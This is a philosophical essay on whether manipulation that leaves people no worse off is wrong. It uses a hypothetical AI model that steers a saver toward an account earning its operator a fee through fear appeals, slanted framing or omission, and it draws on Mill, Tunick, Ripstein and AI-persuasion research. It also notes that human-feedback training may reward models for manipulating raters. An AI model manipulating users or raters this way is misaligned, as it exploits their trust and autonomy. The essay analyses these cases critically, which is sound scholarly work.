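# Manipulation without harm: can a test of decisional autonomy judge persuasive AI?

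## What do harm, autonomy and manipulation mean here?

Manipulation is a way of influencing another person's choices that philosophers usually distinguish from giving good reasons and from using force. It often leaves its target worse off, and few people doubt that it is open to criticism when it does. Manipulation that harms nobody is harder to judge. It matters for politics as well as ethics, because John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over competent adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, which seems to rule out restricting harmless manipulation. AI assistants have made the question practical, since they now advise very large numbers of people, sometimes on behalf of a company with a stake in the advice.

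A woman has $10,000 to put away for a year and asks an AI assistant which of two savings accounts to open. Account A pays 4.2 per cent interest and charges $20 a year, while account B pays 4 per cent and has no charge. Either way she ends the year with $10,400, and she has no other reason to prefer one, so the accounts are equally good for her. But the assistant's operator, the company that runs it, earns a fee whenever a user opens account A. The bank pays the fee, so it costs her nothing.

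Suppose the assistant replies in one of three ways, each of which leads her to open account A. In the fear answer, it dwells on what would happen to her children if she fell ill, then recommends A as the choice of a parent who plans ahead, although B would protect the children equally well. In the wording answer, it gives her every figure, but describes A as earning her an extra $20 in interest and B as losing her $20 in interest, and mentions the charge only in passing, in neutral terms. In the one-sided answer, it truthfully says that A has a higher rate, a sound bank and a good app, but leaves out the charge and the fact that B's bank and app are just as good. In each case she loses nothing by choosing A and never thinks about it again.

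In a variant of the case, the charge on account A is only $5. A would then leave her with $10,415, which makes it the better account for her, but on her own she would have opened B out of habit. The assistant gives the same answers, the operator collects the same fee, and she finishes the year with $15 more than she would have had with B.

### Harm and wrong

Harming someone is usually understood as making them worse off, but accounts of harm differ on what to compare their position with. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* sets out one of the two most prominent accounts, the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh contrasts this with a temporal account, on which people are harmed if they are worse off than they were before. Few philosophers take the temporal account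 seriously, because the counterexamples to it seem decisive. Unruh thinks these counterexamples can be answered and that we should give up the counterfactual account instead.

An act can be harmful on one account and not on the other. Suppose a salesman steers the woman into a savings account paying 1 per cent. She ends with $10,100, which is more than she started with but $300 less than B would have given her, so he has harmed her on the counterfactual account but not on the temporal one. The case of accounts A and B avoids this dispute because she ends with more than she had and exactly what she would have had from B. In the variant, she is better off on both comparisons. Since a fright is unpleasant in itself, the fear answer also needs the stipulation that her worry passes within a minute and is too slight to count.

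To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they can rightly complain about. Suppose a neighbour lets himself into your house while you are at work, sits on the sofa for an hour and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, but most people would still say you have a complaint. People can also be harmed without being wronged. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old baker, but she wrongs nobody if she competes fairly.

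Philosophers call an act "pro tanto" wrong when there is a moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, the interrogator is right to go ahead, but he should use a method that isn't manipulative if he has one. So whether the woman with the savings has a complaint against the operator is a separate question from whether the assistant should have answered differently, all things considered.

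In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) use "harm" to cover more than being worse off. They hold that manipulation always involves a harm, even when a well-meaning manipulator leaves his target healthier and richer, because it damages the process by which the person decides. A writer who finds no harm in such a case disagrees with them partly over vocabulary. If we keep "harm" for being worse off, and use "damage to autonomy" for what they would be describing in the savings case, we can at least ask whether damage to autonomy matters when the person is no worse off.

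### Decisional autonomy

Decisional autonomy is a person's ability to make decisions for themselves, based on their own desires and reasons, without another's control. Philosophers more often discuss a broader idea, individual autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are not the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Because this description already refers to manipulation, defining manipulation as influence that damages autonomy would be circular without an independent account of at least one of the two.

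*Autonomy*, a reference article on moral philosophy and bioethics, distinguishes autonomy as a capacity of persons from autonomy as a property of particular decisions. Someone who is able to govern her own life can still make a decision non-autonomously, for instance under coercion. The savings case is about a single decision, since being frightened once by an assistant does not take away the woman's general ability to run her life.

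Philosophers often split autonomy into two conditions, competence and authenticity. A competent person can think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Her choice is authentic if she would, on reflection, recognise the values and motives behind it as her own. Susser and colleagues set a less demanding standard. They count emotions and convictions as part of deliberation, and they don't require a person to reflect on every choice, so long as she could in principle reflect on her motives and endorse them. A woman who opens account B out of habit may easily meet this standard.

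Autonomy, in the sense of governing oneself, is different from having many options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee a greater range of options later, or the opportunities one most wants. If account B closed to new customers tomorrow, the woman would have one fewer account to choose from, but her decision about A could still be entirely her own. Some definitions of autonomy are broader. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, also includes the opportunity and freedom to put one's choices into effect.

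Autonomy and being well informed are harder to separate. The woman might skip the small print of both accounts because her evening is worth more to her than $20, and her ignorance would then be her own doing. But a false belief can keep people from reaching goals they have set for themselves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation says this can plausibly count as a loss of some form of autonomy. So her ignorance does not by itself show that someone else controlled her decision, though it may matter who caused it.

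A person can decide for herself and still decide badly. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes a view on which any values are compatible with autonomy, provided the person accepts them on her own. A rival view requires that she be able to correct her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones, so plainly self-destructive values may indicate a lack of autonomy. The savings case does not depend on which view is right, because there is nothing odd about wanting a decent return and security for one's children.

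### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

The table sets five kinds of influence side by side, with an everyday example of each and a version that uses the two accounts.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Everyday example | With the two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine | A friend shows you the timetable to argue for the earlier train | In the variant, the assistant shows her the sum that puts A $15 ahead |
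| Manipulation | Interferes with how the person decides, by neither sound reasons nor force | A father sighs that this may be his last Christmas, so that his daughter will cancel her trip | Disputed: perhaps any of the three answers |
| Deception | Plants a false belief | Someone invents a visit from their mother to get their partner to clean the house | The assistant tells her that B's bank is about to fail |
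| Coercion | Constrains the options until only one is reasonable | A landlord threatens to evict a tenant unless she repaints the flat | The operator threatens to freeze her current account unless she opens A |
| Nudging | Alters the setting of a choice and leaves the options open | A canteen manager puts the fruit at eye level | The operator's app lists A first |

These categories overlap. The invented visit is an example from Susser and colleagues, who treat deception as a special case of manipulation because planting a false belief is one of several ways to steer someone without their noticing. They don't treat all nudges as manipulative. A nutrition label does not seem manipulative to them, because it encourages shoppers to slow down and think. Placing fruit at eye level plausibly is manipulative, because it works outside the customer's awareness and exploits a bias, though they add that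 it may still be justified.

Definitions of a nudge also differ on motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes nudges as attempts to get people to make better choices, while Susser and colleagues apply the term to any deliberate change in the setting of a choice that is meant to influence the result. Listing account A first in an app to earn a fee is a nudge only in the wider sense.

Manipulation can't be defined simply as any influence other than rational persuasion and coercion. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer very little reason to believe anything about how they usually dress, and doesn't coerce the employer either, but hardly anybody would call it manipulation. The tactics that people do call manipulative vary widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists charm, nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement).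 Some philosophers have argued that such tactics all bypass reason, others that they all involve trickery, and others that they all apply pressure.

Even in the case of the father and his last Christmas, the verdict depends on the definition of manipulation. Suppose his daughter sees exactly what he is doing and cancels her trip anyway. Many people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, would say he probably tried to manipulate her but failed to hide his influence.

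None of the three answers about the accounts closes off an option, so none is coercive. None contains a false figure either. But the one-sided answer may well leave the woman believing that A is the better account, which is untrue in the original case. People disagree about whether true statements that produce a false belief count as deception.

### Why the question arises for AI

Salespeople steered customers towards whatever paid them a commission long before computers. An AI assistant that does the same differs first in scale. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before. With that many users, a habit of phrasing that swayed only a few people in a hundred would sway millions. They also report that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI conversations or deploy AI sales agents on their websites, so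 the savings case is close to existing business practice.

These conversations are also private. A regulator or a rival bank can read a billboard, but only one woman sees the answer about the children. Researchers outside the companies have limited access to records of real conversations, and Bengio and colleagues say this makes it harder to find out how the systems affect their users.

Persuasive systems can also adapt to the person using them. Writing about advertising platforms in 2019, Susser and colleagues worried about interfaces that use data about each user's weaknesses to change in real time. A conversational assistant may not need surveillance to do this, because the user may volunteer the information, for example by mentioning her children. It is unclear how much this tailoring adds to persuasion. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which personalisation made AI messages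 more persuasive, by roughly 3 percentage points, and others that found a small effect or none. They also find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory so far, or that it is more effective there than material people write.

The last difference concerns intention. The assistant could frighten parents without anyone at the operator having told it to. The company might have trained it on a record of which answers led users to open account A, and answers that mentioned children happened to do well. Something similar can happen without any commercial aim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its later ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward a model for manipulating its raters.

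The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes several ways philosophers can handle this. They can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and conclude that the assistant does not manipulate anyone. They can say that it manipulates in a looser sense. They can also ask whether its way of influencing people reflects any concern for how that influence works, or consider whether its designers took too little care. Even for humans, the requirement may be weaker than it looks. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate without planning to mislead anyone. It is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants and to be reckless about the means, and the manipulator need not be aware of having that aim. On her view, a human adviser who gave the fear answer without considering whether the fear was relevant could not excuse himself by saying that he never meant to mislead. A trained system,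 however, may lack even the aim that Baron requires.

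## What did Mill say about influence that injures no one?

Philosophers call Mill's rule about preventing harm to others the principle of liberty, or the harm principle. In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill adds that people's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason for using power over them against their will. Power here includes legal punishment and the pressure of public opinion, but not reasoning with people, persuading them or entreating them, which Mill allows for their own good. The principle also protects what people do together, if everyone involved gives "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Two friends may play cards for money, but a player who marks the cards can't appeal to the principle, because his opponent has not agreed to play against a cheat.

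### What counts as harm

Almost anything a person does affects somebody else. A man who drinks every evening may set a bad example and do less for his country than he could. In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that society can bear such effects for the sake of freedom if the man breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no "perceptible hurt" to an assignable individual, meaning a particular person other than himself. Society may step in when there is "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. For example, Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, though he would not punish anyone simply for being drunk.

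Mill also says that people must not injure those interests of others that "ought to be considered as rights". Tunick (2022), in *John Stuart Mill's Passage on Pimps and the Limits on Free Speech*, makes this part of the definition of harm, alongside definite damage and perceptible hurt. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to a later paper by Tunick, argues that harm need not involve rights. Mill writes that people can hurt others without violating their rights, and that public opinion may then punish them but the law may not. He also grants that candidates who fail a competitive examination suffer a loss, but thinks society should interfere only if the winners used fraud, treachery or force. If that loss counts as harm, harm is necessary for interference but does not always justify it.

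The woman choosing between accounts A and B suffers no harm on either definition, but the assistant also advises other people. Someone with $2,000 to save would earn only $4 more in interest from A and would pay the same $20 charge, so an assistant that recommended A to everyone would cost him $16. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that the law may need to prohibit a whole type of action even though some instances are harmless. Mill's principle could therefore allow a rule against recommending A indiscriminately, which would cover the woman's conversation too. But the rule would exist to protect the other savers, and it would give no reason to think that she has a complaint of her own.

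In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill's list of acts injurious to others includes "falsehood or duplicity in dealing with them" and taking unfair advantage of them, both separate from causing loss. He thinks such acts deserve moral condemnation and, in grave cases, punishment. An operator that doesn't disclose its fee might be guilty of duplicity, but Mill doesn't say whether duplicity injures someone if it causes her no loss.

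### Why choosing for oneself matters

In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that choice is valuable because people use their judgement only when they make a choice, and judgement, like muscle, improves only with use. He accepts that others could guide a person "in some good path" and keep him out of harm's way without his using his judgement, but he questions how much such a person would be worth as a human being.

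Similarly, Mill says that people have a character if their desires and impulses express their own nature, as they have developed it themselves. Someone whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. This looks like a promising objection to an adviser who creates a wish and then offers to satisfy it.

But it is hard to say which desires are our own. Macleod's *Mill on Autonomy* explains that Mill thought upbringing and society shape everyone's character, so a desire can be mine even though other people gave it to me. Macleod doubts we can draw a clear line between influence that is compatible with autonomy and influence that violates it. He thinks the most troublesome cases may be those of coercion that the person cannot see. He finds two checks in Mill: using psychology to trace how we acquired a trait, and comparing our lives with those of people who live differently.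 Both seem better suited to what someone has absorbed over a childhood than to a brief worry about which savings account to open.

Mill is writing mainly about custom and a person's whole plan of life, which limits what the chapter can tell us about one small decision. In the variant of the savings case, the woman would have opened B out of habit, and Mill says that people who do something merely because it is the custom make no choice. If the same is true of habit, the assistant's answer displaces little judgement. The argument is also not specific to manipulation. Someone who let an assistant pick her job, friends and holidays without reading its reasons would be letting her judgement waste away, even if those reasons were always sound.

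Scholars also disagree about why Mill values choice. Tunick reads Mill as valuing decisional autonomy for its own sake. Macleod thinks Mill's work as a whole makes happiness the final test. On this reading, choice matters because people are usually happier living in their own way and because societies need original people to improve. If Macleod is right, Mill would have little reason to object to a single manipulation that left everyone as happy as before, though he could still object to a practice that made people passive.

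### Should a person be free to be a pimp?

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that society must tolerate gambling and sex outside marriage, and he asks whether it must also tolerate people who make a living by encouraging these activities.

Mill begins by arguing that whatever people may do, others may advise them to do. He grants that advising someone is a social act, which suggests that society may control it. But he reasons that people who are free to act as they think best, at their own risk, must also be free to consult one another about what to do. For example, if a man may bet his wages on a horse, he may ask a friend whether he should, and the friend may say yes.

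Mill finds the question doubtful only when the adviser makes a living by promoting something that society and the state consider an evil. A friend who recommends gambling because he enjoys it gains nothing by his advice. A greengrocer who recommends his own apples does gain, but nobody thinks apples are an evil. The pimp and the keeper of a gambling house both make a living from something considered an evil.

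Mill then sets out arguments on each side. The argument for toleration is that making a living from an otherwise permissible activity can't make it a crime. If society has no business deciding that a private choice is wrong, one person should be as free to persuade as another is to dissuade. The opposing argument is that the state may not punish gamblers on the ground that gambling is bad, but it may treat the question as open to dispute. It may then try to exclude advisers who cannot be impartial because they profit from one answer. People would lose nothing by choosing "on their own prompting", wisely or foolishly, as free as possible from those who stimulate their inclinations for gain. By this reasoning, people could gamble at home or in private clubs, but the state could ban public gambling houses. Mill admits that a ban would never eliminate these houses and could at most drive them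 into secrecy.

The interested-adviser test comes from this second set of arguments. The test is whether the influence comes from a party that gains from one particular choice. It depends on who is advising and why, not how they do it, so a gambling-house keeper who quoted the exact odds would still be an interested adviser.

Mill says that the case against the pimp has "considerable force", but he will not decide whether it justifies the anomaly of punishing the procurer while the people he procures for go free. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* warns that even his remark that these people "must be" allowed to go free may only be what an imagined opponent would say. The same caution applies more strongly to the wish that people choose on their own prompting, because Mill introduces it with the words "it may be urged".

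Mill adds that there is even less reason to interfere with ordinary buying and selling on such grounds. People can overuse almost anything they buy, and the seller profits if they do. He makes a limited exception for sellers of strong drink. He calls their interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justifies the state in imposing restrictions and demanding guarantees, but not in banning their trade, because they also serve people who drink sensibly.

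### Three ways to complete the argument

Mill does not explain why an adviser's profit should matter if the advice harms nobody. Tunick, a political scientist, offers three arguments that Mill could have had in mind.

The first is that pimps harm others. A pimp who pressures a prostitute or a client into unprotected sex exposes them to disease without their consent, and the principle of liberty would let the state punish him for that. Tunick thinks this is the least likely of the three. Mill gave evidence against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which let the authorities examine suspected prostitutes and detain those who were infected. He testified that women chose prostitution voluntarily, and he blamed the soldiers who visited them, not the women, for infecting the soldiers' wives. The argument also makes the pimp's profit irrelevant, since forcing someone into a dangerous act is just as harmful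 when nobody pays for it.

The second argument is that pimps undermine decisional autonomy. Tunick points out that the principle of liberty also applies to private individuals, though we usually read it as a limit on whom society may punish. Mill's wording supports him, since the first chapter of *On Liberty* restricts interference by people acting "individually or collectively". A pimp who overpowers a client's will for money breaks this rule even if the client comes to no harm, so a state that restrains the pimp is enforcing the principle of liberty. Tunick doesn't count lost autonomy as a harm in this argument, so it would justify restricting harmless influence, even influence that leads to good choices. The state could also restrain a fundraiser who overpowered someone's will to get a donation for a hospital.

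The third argument is that pimps exert an immoral influence. Mill considered prostitution immoral, and he wanted the state to promote moral progress, for instance by subsidising literature. The state might therefore restrain people who profit from steering others towards choices it regards as bad. Taken alone, this argument is close to legal moralism, the view that the state may punish harmless immorality, which the principle of liberty rules out. Tunick avoids the conflict by combining this argument with the previous one. The state may consider punishment only if the influence undermines someone's autonomy, and should punish only if the influence is also immoral. On this view, the state could imprison the pimp but would leave the fundraiser alone because his cause is good.

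Tunick answers the puzzle about profit with an 1869 review of a book on labour, in which Mill wrote that the number of people who do something can change its character. A state might let a man fight a duel over a personal injury but forbid a band of men to attack one person. Pimps as a class, with a shared interest and money to spend, could sway more people than a lone believer in free love. An assistant that gives the same slanted advice to millions of users is more like the class than the lone believer.

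### Is manipulation a use of power?

Only the second of the three arguments could apply to manipulation that is both harmless and morally innocent. It depends on treating manipulation as power used against someone's will, which Tunick states as an assumption. If the pimp's influence amounts to coercion, restraining him enforces the principle of liberty. But the woman who opens account A after the fear answer wants to open it, and the answer did not coerce her. Mill permits persuading and entreating as ways of changing someone's mind, but he does not say whether he permits manipulation.

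Mill's clearest examples of coercion involve dependence. Landlords can make their tenants vote a certain way, and employers can do the same to their workers. The law of his day gave a husband his wife's property and compelled her to live with him, so Mill saw some ground for regarding everything she did as coerced. A pimp may have a similar hold over a prostitute. The assistant has no such hold over the woman, who can close the app and go to her bank. When the young Mill wrote about priests who pressed their parishioners for money, he asked how anyone could define moral coercion, but said he had no space to pursue the question.

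Advertising is nearer to the savings case. According to Tunick, Mill found it useful because he learned about new books from advertisements and advertised his own. But he complained, in early editions of his *Principles of Political Economy*, that the abuse of advertising was as conspicuous as its use. He criticised private schoolmasters for advertising whatever the public cared about, regardless of its merit. He also suggested that advertising may make fraud easier, because it lets a business live on casual customers instead of earning a reputation for honesty. Tunick reasonably concludes that Mill wanted people's choices to be informed as well as voluntary. But Mill's complaints are about bad teaching, bad products and fraud, and they give little support to the idea that an advertiser exercises power over a customer who is merely charmed.

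Mill is more definite about picketing in the 1869 review, where he defends trade unions that press workers to join a strike. He concedes that workers who act from dread of other people's reproaches have their liberty "infringed", but he does not want the law to silence the reproaches. Union members may express their feelings and withhold favours, but they may not violate, or threaten to violate, rights the law guarantees, such as the security of person and property. A picket goes too far if its language or gestures imply a threat of unlawful treatment. None of the assistant's three answers is improper by this standard.

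Mill drew this line differently in 1834, when he also counted "personal annoyance" and personal insult as compulsion. Tunick suggests that Mill was lenient towards pickets because he thought unions might be serving the common good, and an operator collecting a fee could not claim leniency on that ground.

Tunick thinks Mill's position is essentially the one T. M. Scanlon later set out. On Scanlon's "Millian Principle", a speaker who persuades people to act by pointing out reasons is not responsible for what they do, because they acted on their own judgement. Speech might then lose its protection when it prevents listeners from using their own judgement, as when someone stirs up an excited mob. The fear answer is more open to criticism on this standard than on one that covers only threats. But Mill never states the standard or explains how to tell when listeners are acting on their own judgement.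 The standard also concerns a speaker's responsibility for other people's bad acts, and opening a savings account is not a bad act.

### Did Mill protect all harmless speech?

Tunick says his reading challenges the usual view that Mill would never censor harmless speech. Jacobson (2000), in *Mill on Liberty, Speech, and the Free Society*, goes further than that view and argues that Mill gives people an unqualified right to express any opinion or sentiment, even a harmful one. Mill calls the liberty of expressing opinions "practically inseparable" from the liberty of thought, and Jacobson takes this to mean that speech counts as a person's own business, even though it affects others.

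Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, disagrees about the classification and regards expression as social conduct, which society may in principle regulate. On his reading, Mill still favours leaving expression alone as a general policy, much as he does with trade, except when speech severely damages others. Dale Miller, whose view Tunick summarises, is closer to Jacobson. He thinks Mill treats discussion as self-regarding and would accept rules about the time, place and manner of speech but no censorship.

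The pimp is a hard case for all of them. Mill describes him as someone who advises and offers inducements, and seriously considers whether he should be punished for it. Tunick objects that Jacobson cannot explain this by saying that Mill protects speech and restricts only conduct, because the pimp would be punished for his speech. But Mill never endorses the punishment. His hesitation is evidence that he was unsure whether to protect one kind of harmless speech, not that he would have restricted it.

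Jacobson's reading may also leave more room for regulating a commercial assistant than it seems to. He stresses that Mill qualifies his defence of free trade but not his defence of free speech. A recommendation that earns a fee is both speech and part of a sale. If we classify it as trade, Mill's protection for opinions need not extend to it. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill says that selling to the public is a social act, which the state may in principle control, for example to prevent fraud. His usual objection to such controls is that they don't work.

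### The two savings accounts

The operator's fee makes it an interested adviser, so the interested-adviser test counts against all three of the assistant's answers. The test would count equally against a fourth answer that set out every figure neutrally and then recommended A, so we cannot use it to explain what is wrong with the fear answer in particular.

Mill's argument against the pimp also requires that the state regard the conduct as an evil, and no state disapproves of opening a savings account. The woman's case belongs with ordinary buying and selling, where Mill sees even less reason to interfere. On Tunick's combined view, too, there would be no immoral influence to counteract, even if the fear answer undermined her autonomy. To restrict the answer for her sake, we would have to rely on the autonomy argument alone and show that frightening her was an exercise of power against her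 will.

The result depends on the product. Suppose an online casino runs the assistant, which notices that a user is lonely and urges him to stay for another bet. A state that permits gambling may still consider it bad for people, so both of Mill's conditions hold. His argument is then as strong as he thought it was against the gambling house, even if the user wins that night. That would support restricting some paid persuasion, but not a general ban on manipulation.

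Mill would have fewer doubts about a milder rule that made the assistant disclose its fee. He accepts compulsory warning labels on poisons because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. Disclosure would similarly leave the woman free to open account A, and she could hardly wish not to know that her adviser was being paid to recommend it. The comparison is weaker in that a poison label may save the buyer's life, whereas knowing about the fee would not protect the woman from any loss.

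## Can influence wrong a person it leaves no worse off?

If the woman with the savings has a complaint about the fear answer, it can't be about money. She might say that losing control of her decision was itself a harm, or that the operator wronged her without harming her. Or she may have no complaint about manipulation itself, only about something else, such as a broken promise of impartial advice. Each of these views is hardest to defend in the variant where she ends up $15 richer.

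### Is lost autonomy a harm?

Some readers of Mill think he would have called a violation of autonomy a harm. According to Tunick, John Gray argues that Mill counted autonomy among our most vital interests, which suggests that violating it could be a harm in itself. Riley goes further in his guidebook to *On Liberty*, arguing that coercive interference always causes the other person perceptible damage. He cites a passage in *Utilitarianism* where Mill treats wrongful interference with people's freedom as a way of hurting them.

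Tunick thinks this passage is weak evidence. Mill gives no example of what he means by interference, and he writes "hurt" rather than "harm". Even if Riley is right, his claim is about coercion, and the fear answer didn't coerce anyone. Gray's claim is broad enough to include the fear answer, but a small setback to a vital interest, such as a sneeze is to health, need not be a harm.

Joseph Raz builds autonomy into the definition of harm. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that we harm people when we take away their opportunities or their ability to use them, because an autonomous life requires both. Someone who shut a school-leaver out of every trade but one would harm her on this account, even if she would have picked that trade anyway. But Raz thinks manipulation leaves people's options alone and distorts how they choose among them. The fear answer took no option from the woman,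 and a minute later she could use her options as well as before, so it is hard to count it as a harm in Raz's sense. He also thinks that coercion and manipulation have come to express contempt for people, whatever their consequences, so she could still complain that she was insulted.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from the result of persuasion, as when a chatbot gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and unintentionally sets off an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the manipulative elements of the persuasion itself and damages the person's autonomy or "cognitive integrity". Rational persuasion does no process harm, provided the audience can follow it. On this view, an assistant that overwhelmed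 the woman with technical terms she couldn't understand would be manipulating her under the guise of reasoning.

The 2024 paper attributes the idea that manipulation inherently involves some harm to "many accounts". In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) state without qualification that manipulation "always creates process harm", because it does not respect the target's deliberative autonomy and tries to subvert it. Whether outcome harm follows depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. On these definitions, the fear answer did process harm but no outcome harm in both the original case and the variant.

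But the argument moves from disrespect to harm without explanation. The earlier paper quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle, whom both cite, on the pro tanto *wrongness* of manipulation, which is not the same as harm. The difference is clearest when manipulation fails. Suppose the woman laughs at the fear answer and opens account B. Akbulut and colleagues say that attempts at manipulation can harm people regardless of their impact, but she has deliberated as well as she ever does. If she has a complaint, it is that the assistant tried to get round her judgement, which is better described as a wrong done to her than as a harm.

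This hardly matters for testing a model before release, when developers can observe what it attempts but not how it will later affect its users. El-Sayed and colleagues also have a practical reason for concentrating on process harm. People choose less well when someone exploits their biases, so preventing this should prevent many bad outcomes. That is a good reason to discourage manipulation in general, but it does not show that this woman suffered a harm.

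### Wrongs that do no harm

Tunick separates lost autonomy from harm with an example from chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. Tunick takes Mill to imply that the case is different if there is time to warn him. A passer-by who seizes him anyway undermines his autonomy and may wrong him, even though this quite possibly saves his life.

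The variant of the savings case is similar in that the assistant has plenty of time to warn the woman, who is about to open B out of habit. It could show her the calculation that puts A $15 ahead, but it frightens her into choosing A instead. She gains $15 but can still object that it could simply have told her. The cases differ in that seizing someone is plainly a use of force, and the assistant uses none.

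In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein argues that Mill's principle cannot explain why the law may punish a trespasser who uses no force and does no damage, like the neighbour who sits on your sofa while you are at work. Ripstein explains this by what he calls the sovereignty principle, that "no one else gets to tell you what to do". He also imagines a dentist who secretly fluoridates a patient's teeth against the patient's clear wishes. The patient may be better off, but the dentist has still wronged him. According to Tunick, Ripstein thinks that describing such cases as harm obscures the principle that explains them.

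Both examples involve something that already belongs to the victim. You decide who enters your house, and a patient decides what goes on his teeth. The dentist also gave his patient no chance to decide, whereas the woman did decide, and the assistant affected only her thinking. To extend Ripstein's principle to her, we would need a reason to think people have a similar claim over how others influence their decisions.

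Massimo Renzo offers one, based on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Renzo thinks a manipulator leaves our ability to respond to reasons intact and uses it for his own ends. The fear answer fits this description well. It works only because the woman cares about her children and acts on that concern, and the operator uses that concern to earn a fee.

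Renzo extends the argument to benevolent manipulation. If I manipulate you into achieving your own goal, I treat your happiness as my end, but I don't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On this view the woman has a complaint in the variant too, and would have one even if the operator earned nothing. But a friend who persuades her with sound reasons also relies on her reasoning to get the result he wants, so Renzo's account needs a way to distinguish exploiting a person's reasoning from appealing to it.

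### What turns on the word

Tunick gives two reasons not to stretch the word "harm" to cover these cases. Doing so would be an unnatural use of the word and would fit poorly with Mill's talk of definite damage and perceptible hurt. It would also hide the difference between making people worse off and restricting their freedom to choose, since such a restriction may even benefit them.

Whether a rule based on harm already covers the fear answer depends on whether we call lost autonomy a harm. If it is one, the principle of liberty permits the state to consider restricting the answer, and we need no further principle. But the state could then also consider restricting the father who sighs that this may be his last Christmas, so the principle would protect much less of ordinary life than it seems to. We would then have to argue that most such harms are too slight to justify legal restriction.

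If lost autonomy is not a harm, anyone who wants to restrict the fear answer for the woman's sake needs another justification, such as Ripstein's sovereignty principle or Tunick's reading of Mill's principle as a limit on private individuals. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Under that rule, even someone who counts a minute's lost autonomy as a harm would have to show that the harm is significant.

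Calling the loss of autonomy a harm also affects how we judge the variant. We normally weigh harms against benefits, so if the fear answer took away a little of the woman's autonomy and gained her $15, we might conclude that she is better off overall and has no complaint. We don't usually treat wrongs this way. If the neighbour left $15 on the sofa, you would still have a complaint. People who want to protect autonomy may therefore do better not to call its loss a harm.

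### Does manipulation threaten autonomy at all?

Sarah Buss disputes the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that manipulation damages autonomy. In a 2005 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that our obligation not to manipulate one another has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". A manipulator usually counts on his target to make a choice, so he has not taken the choice away. Buss also thinks an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation. People falling in love manipulate each other a good deal, and few would want to give up the romance to avoid it.

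One reply is that false beliefs and pressure take away some of people's autonomy by keeping them from their own goals. That hardly explains how the woman with the savings was wronged, since she wanted a decent return and got one. Another reply is that manipulation isn't wrong if an autonomous person would agree to it. This better explains how she could have been wronged. Two people flirting both know roughly what is going on, but she asked a question about savings accounts and would probably have said no if the assistant had first asked whether it might frighten her.

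Manipulation can even support autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most of us would not blame the friend, but it still seems he should have used an honest method if he had one. If so, it is hard to maintain that manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. A defender of the autonomy view could reply that the friend undermined the woman's autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run, or deny that he did anything wrong.

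Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not harm or deceive people, undermine their autonomy or bypass their reason. He describes a cafeteria manager who puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line because people tend to take what they meet first. Gorin thinks the manager manipulates some customers but undermines nobody's autonomy. In another example, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin says James manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques acted autonomously.

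Neither example is decisive. Susser and colleagues would say that the manager does interfere with how his customers decide, so Gorin's intuition about the cafeteria is itself in dispute. In Jacques's case, we could say that James did something terrible without manipulating anybody, since he offered serious arguments to a man who could assess them.

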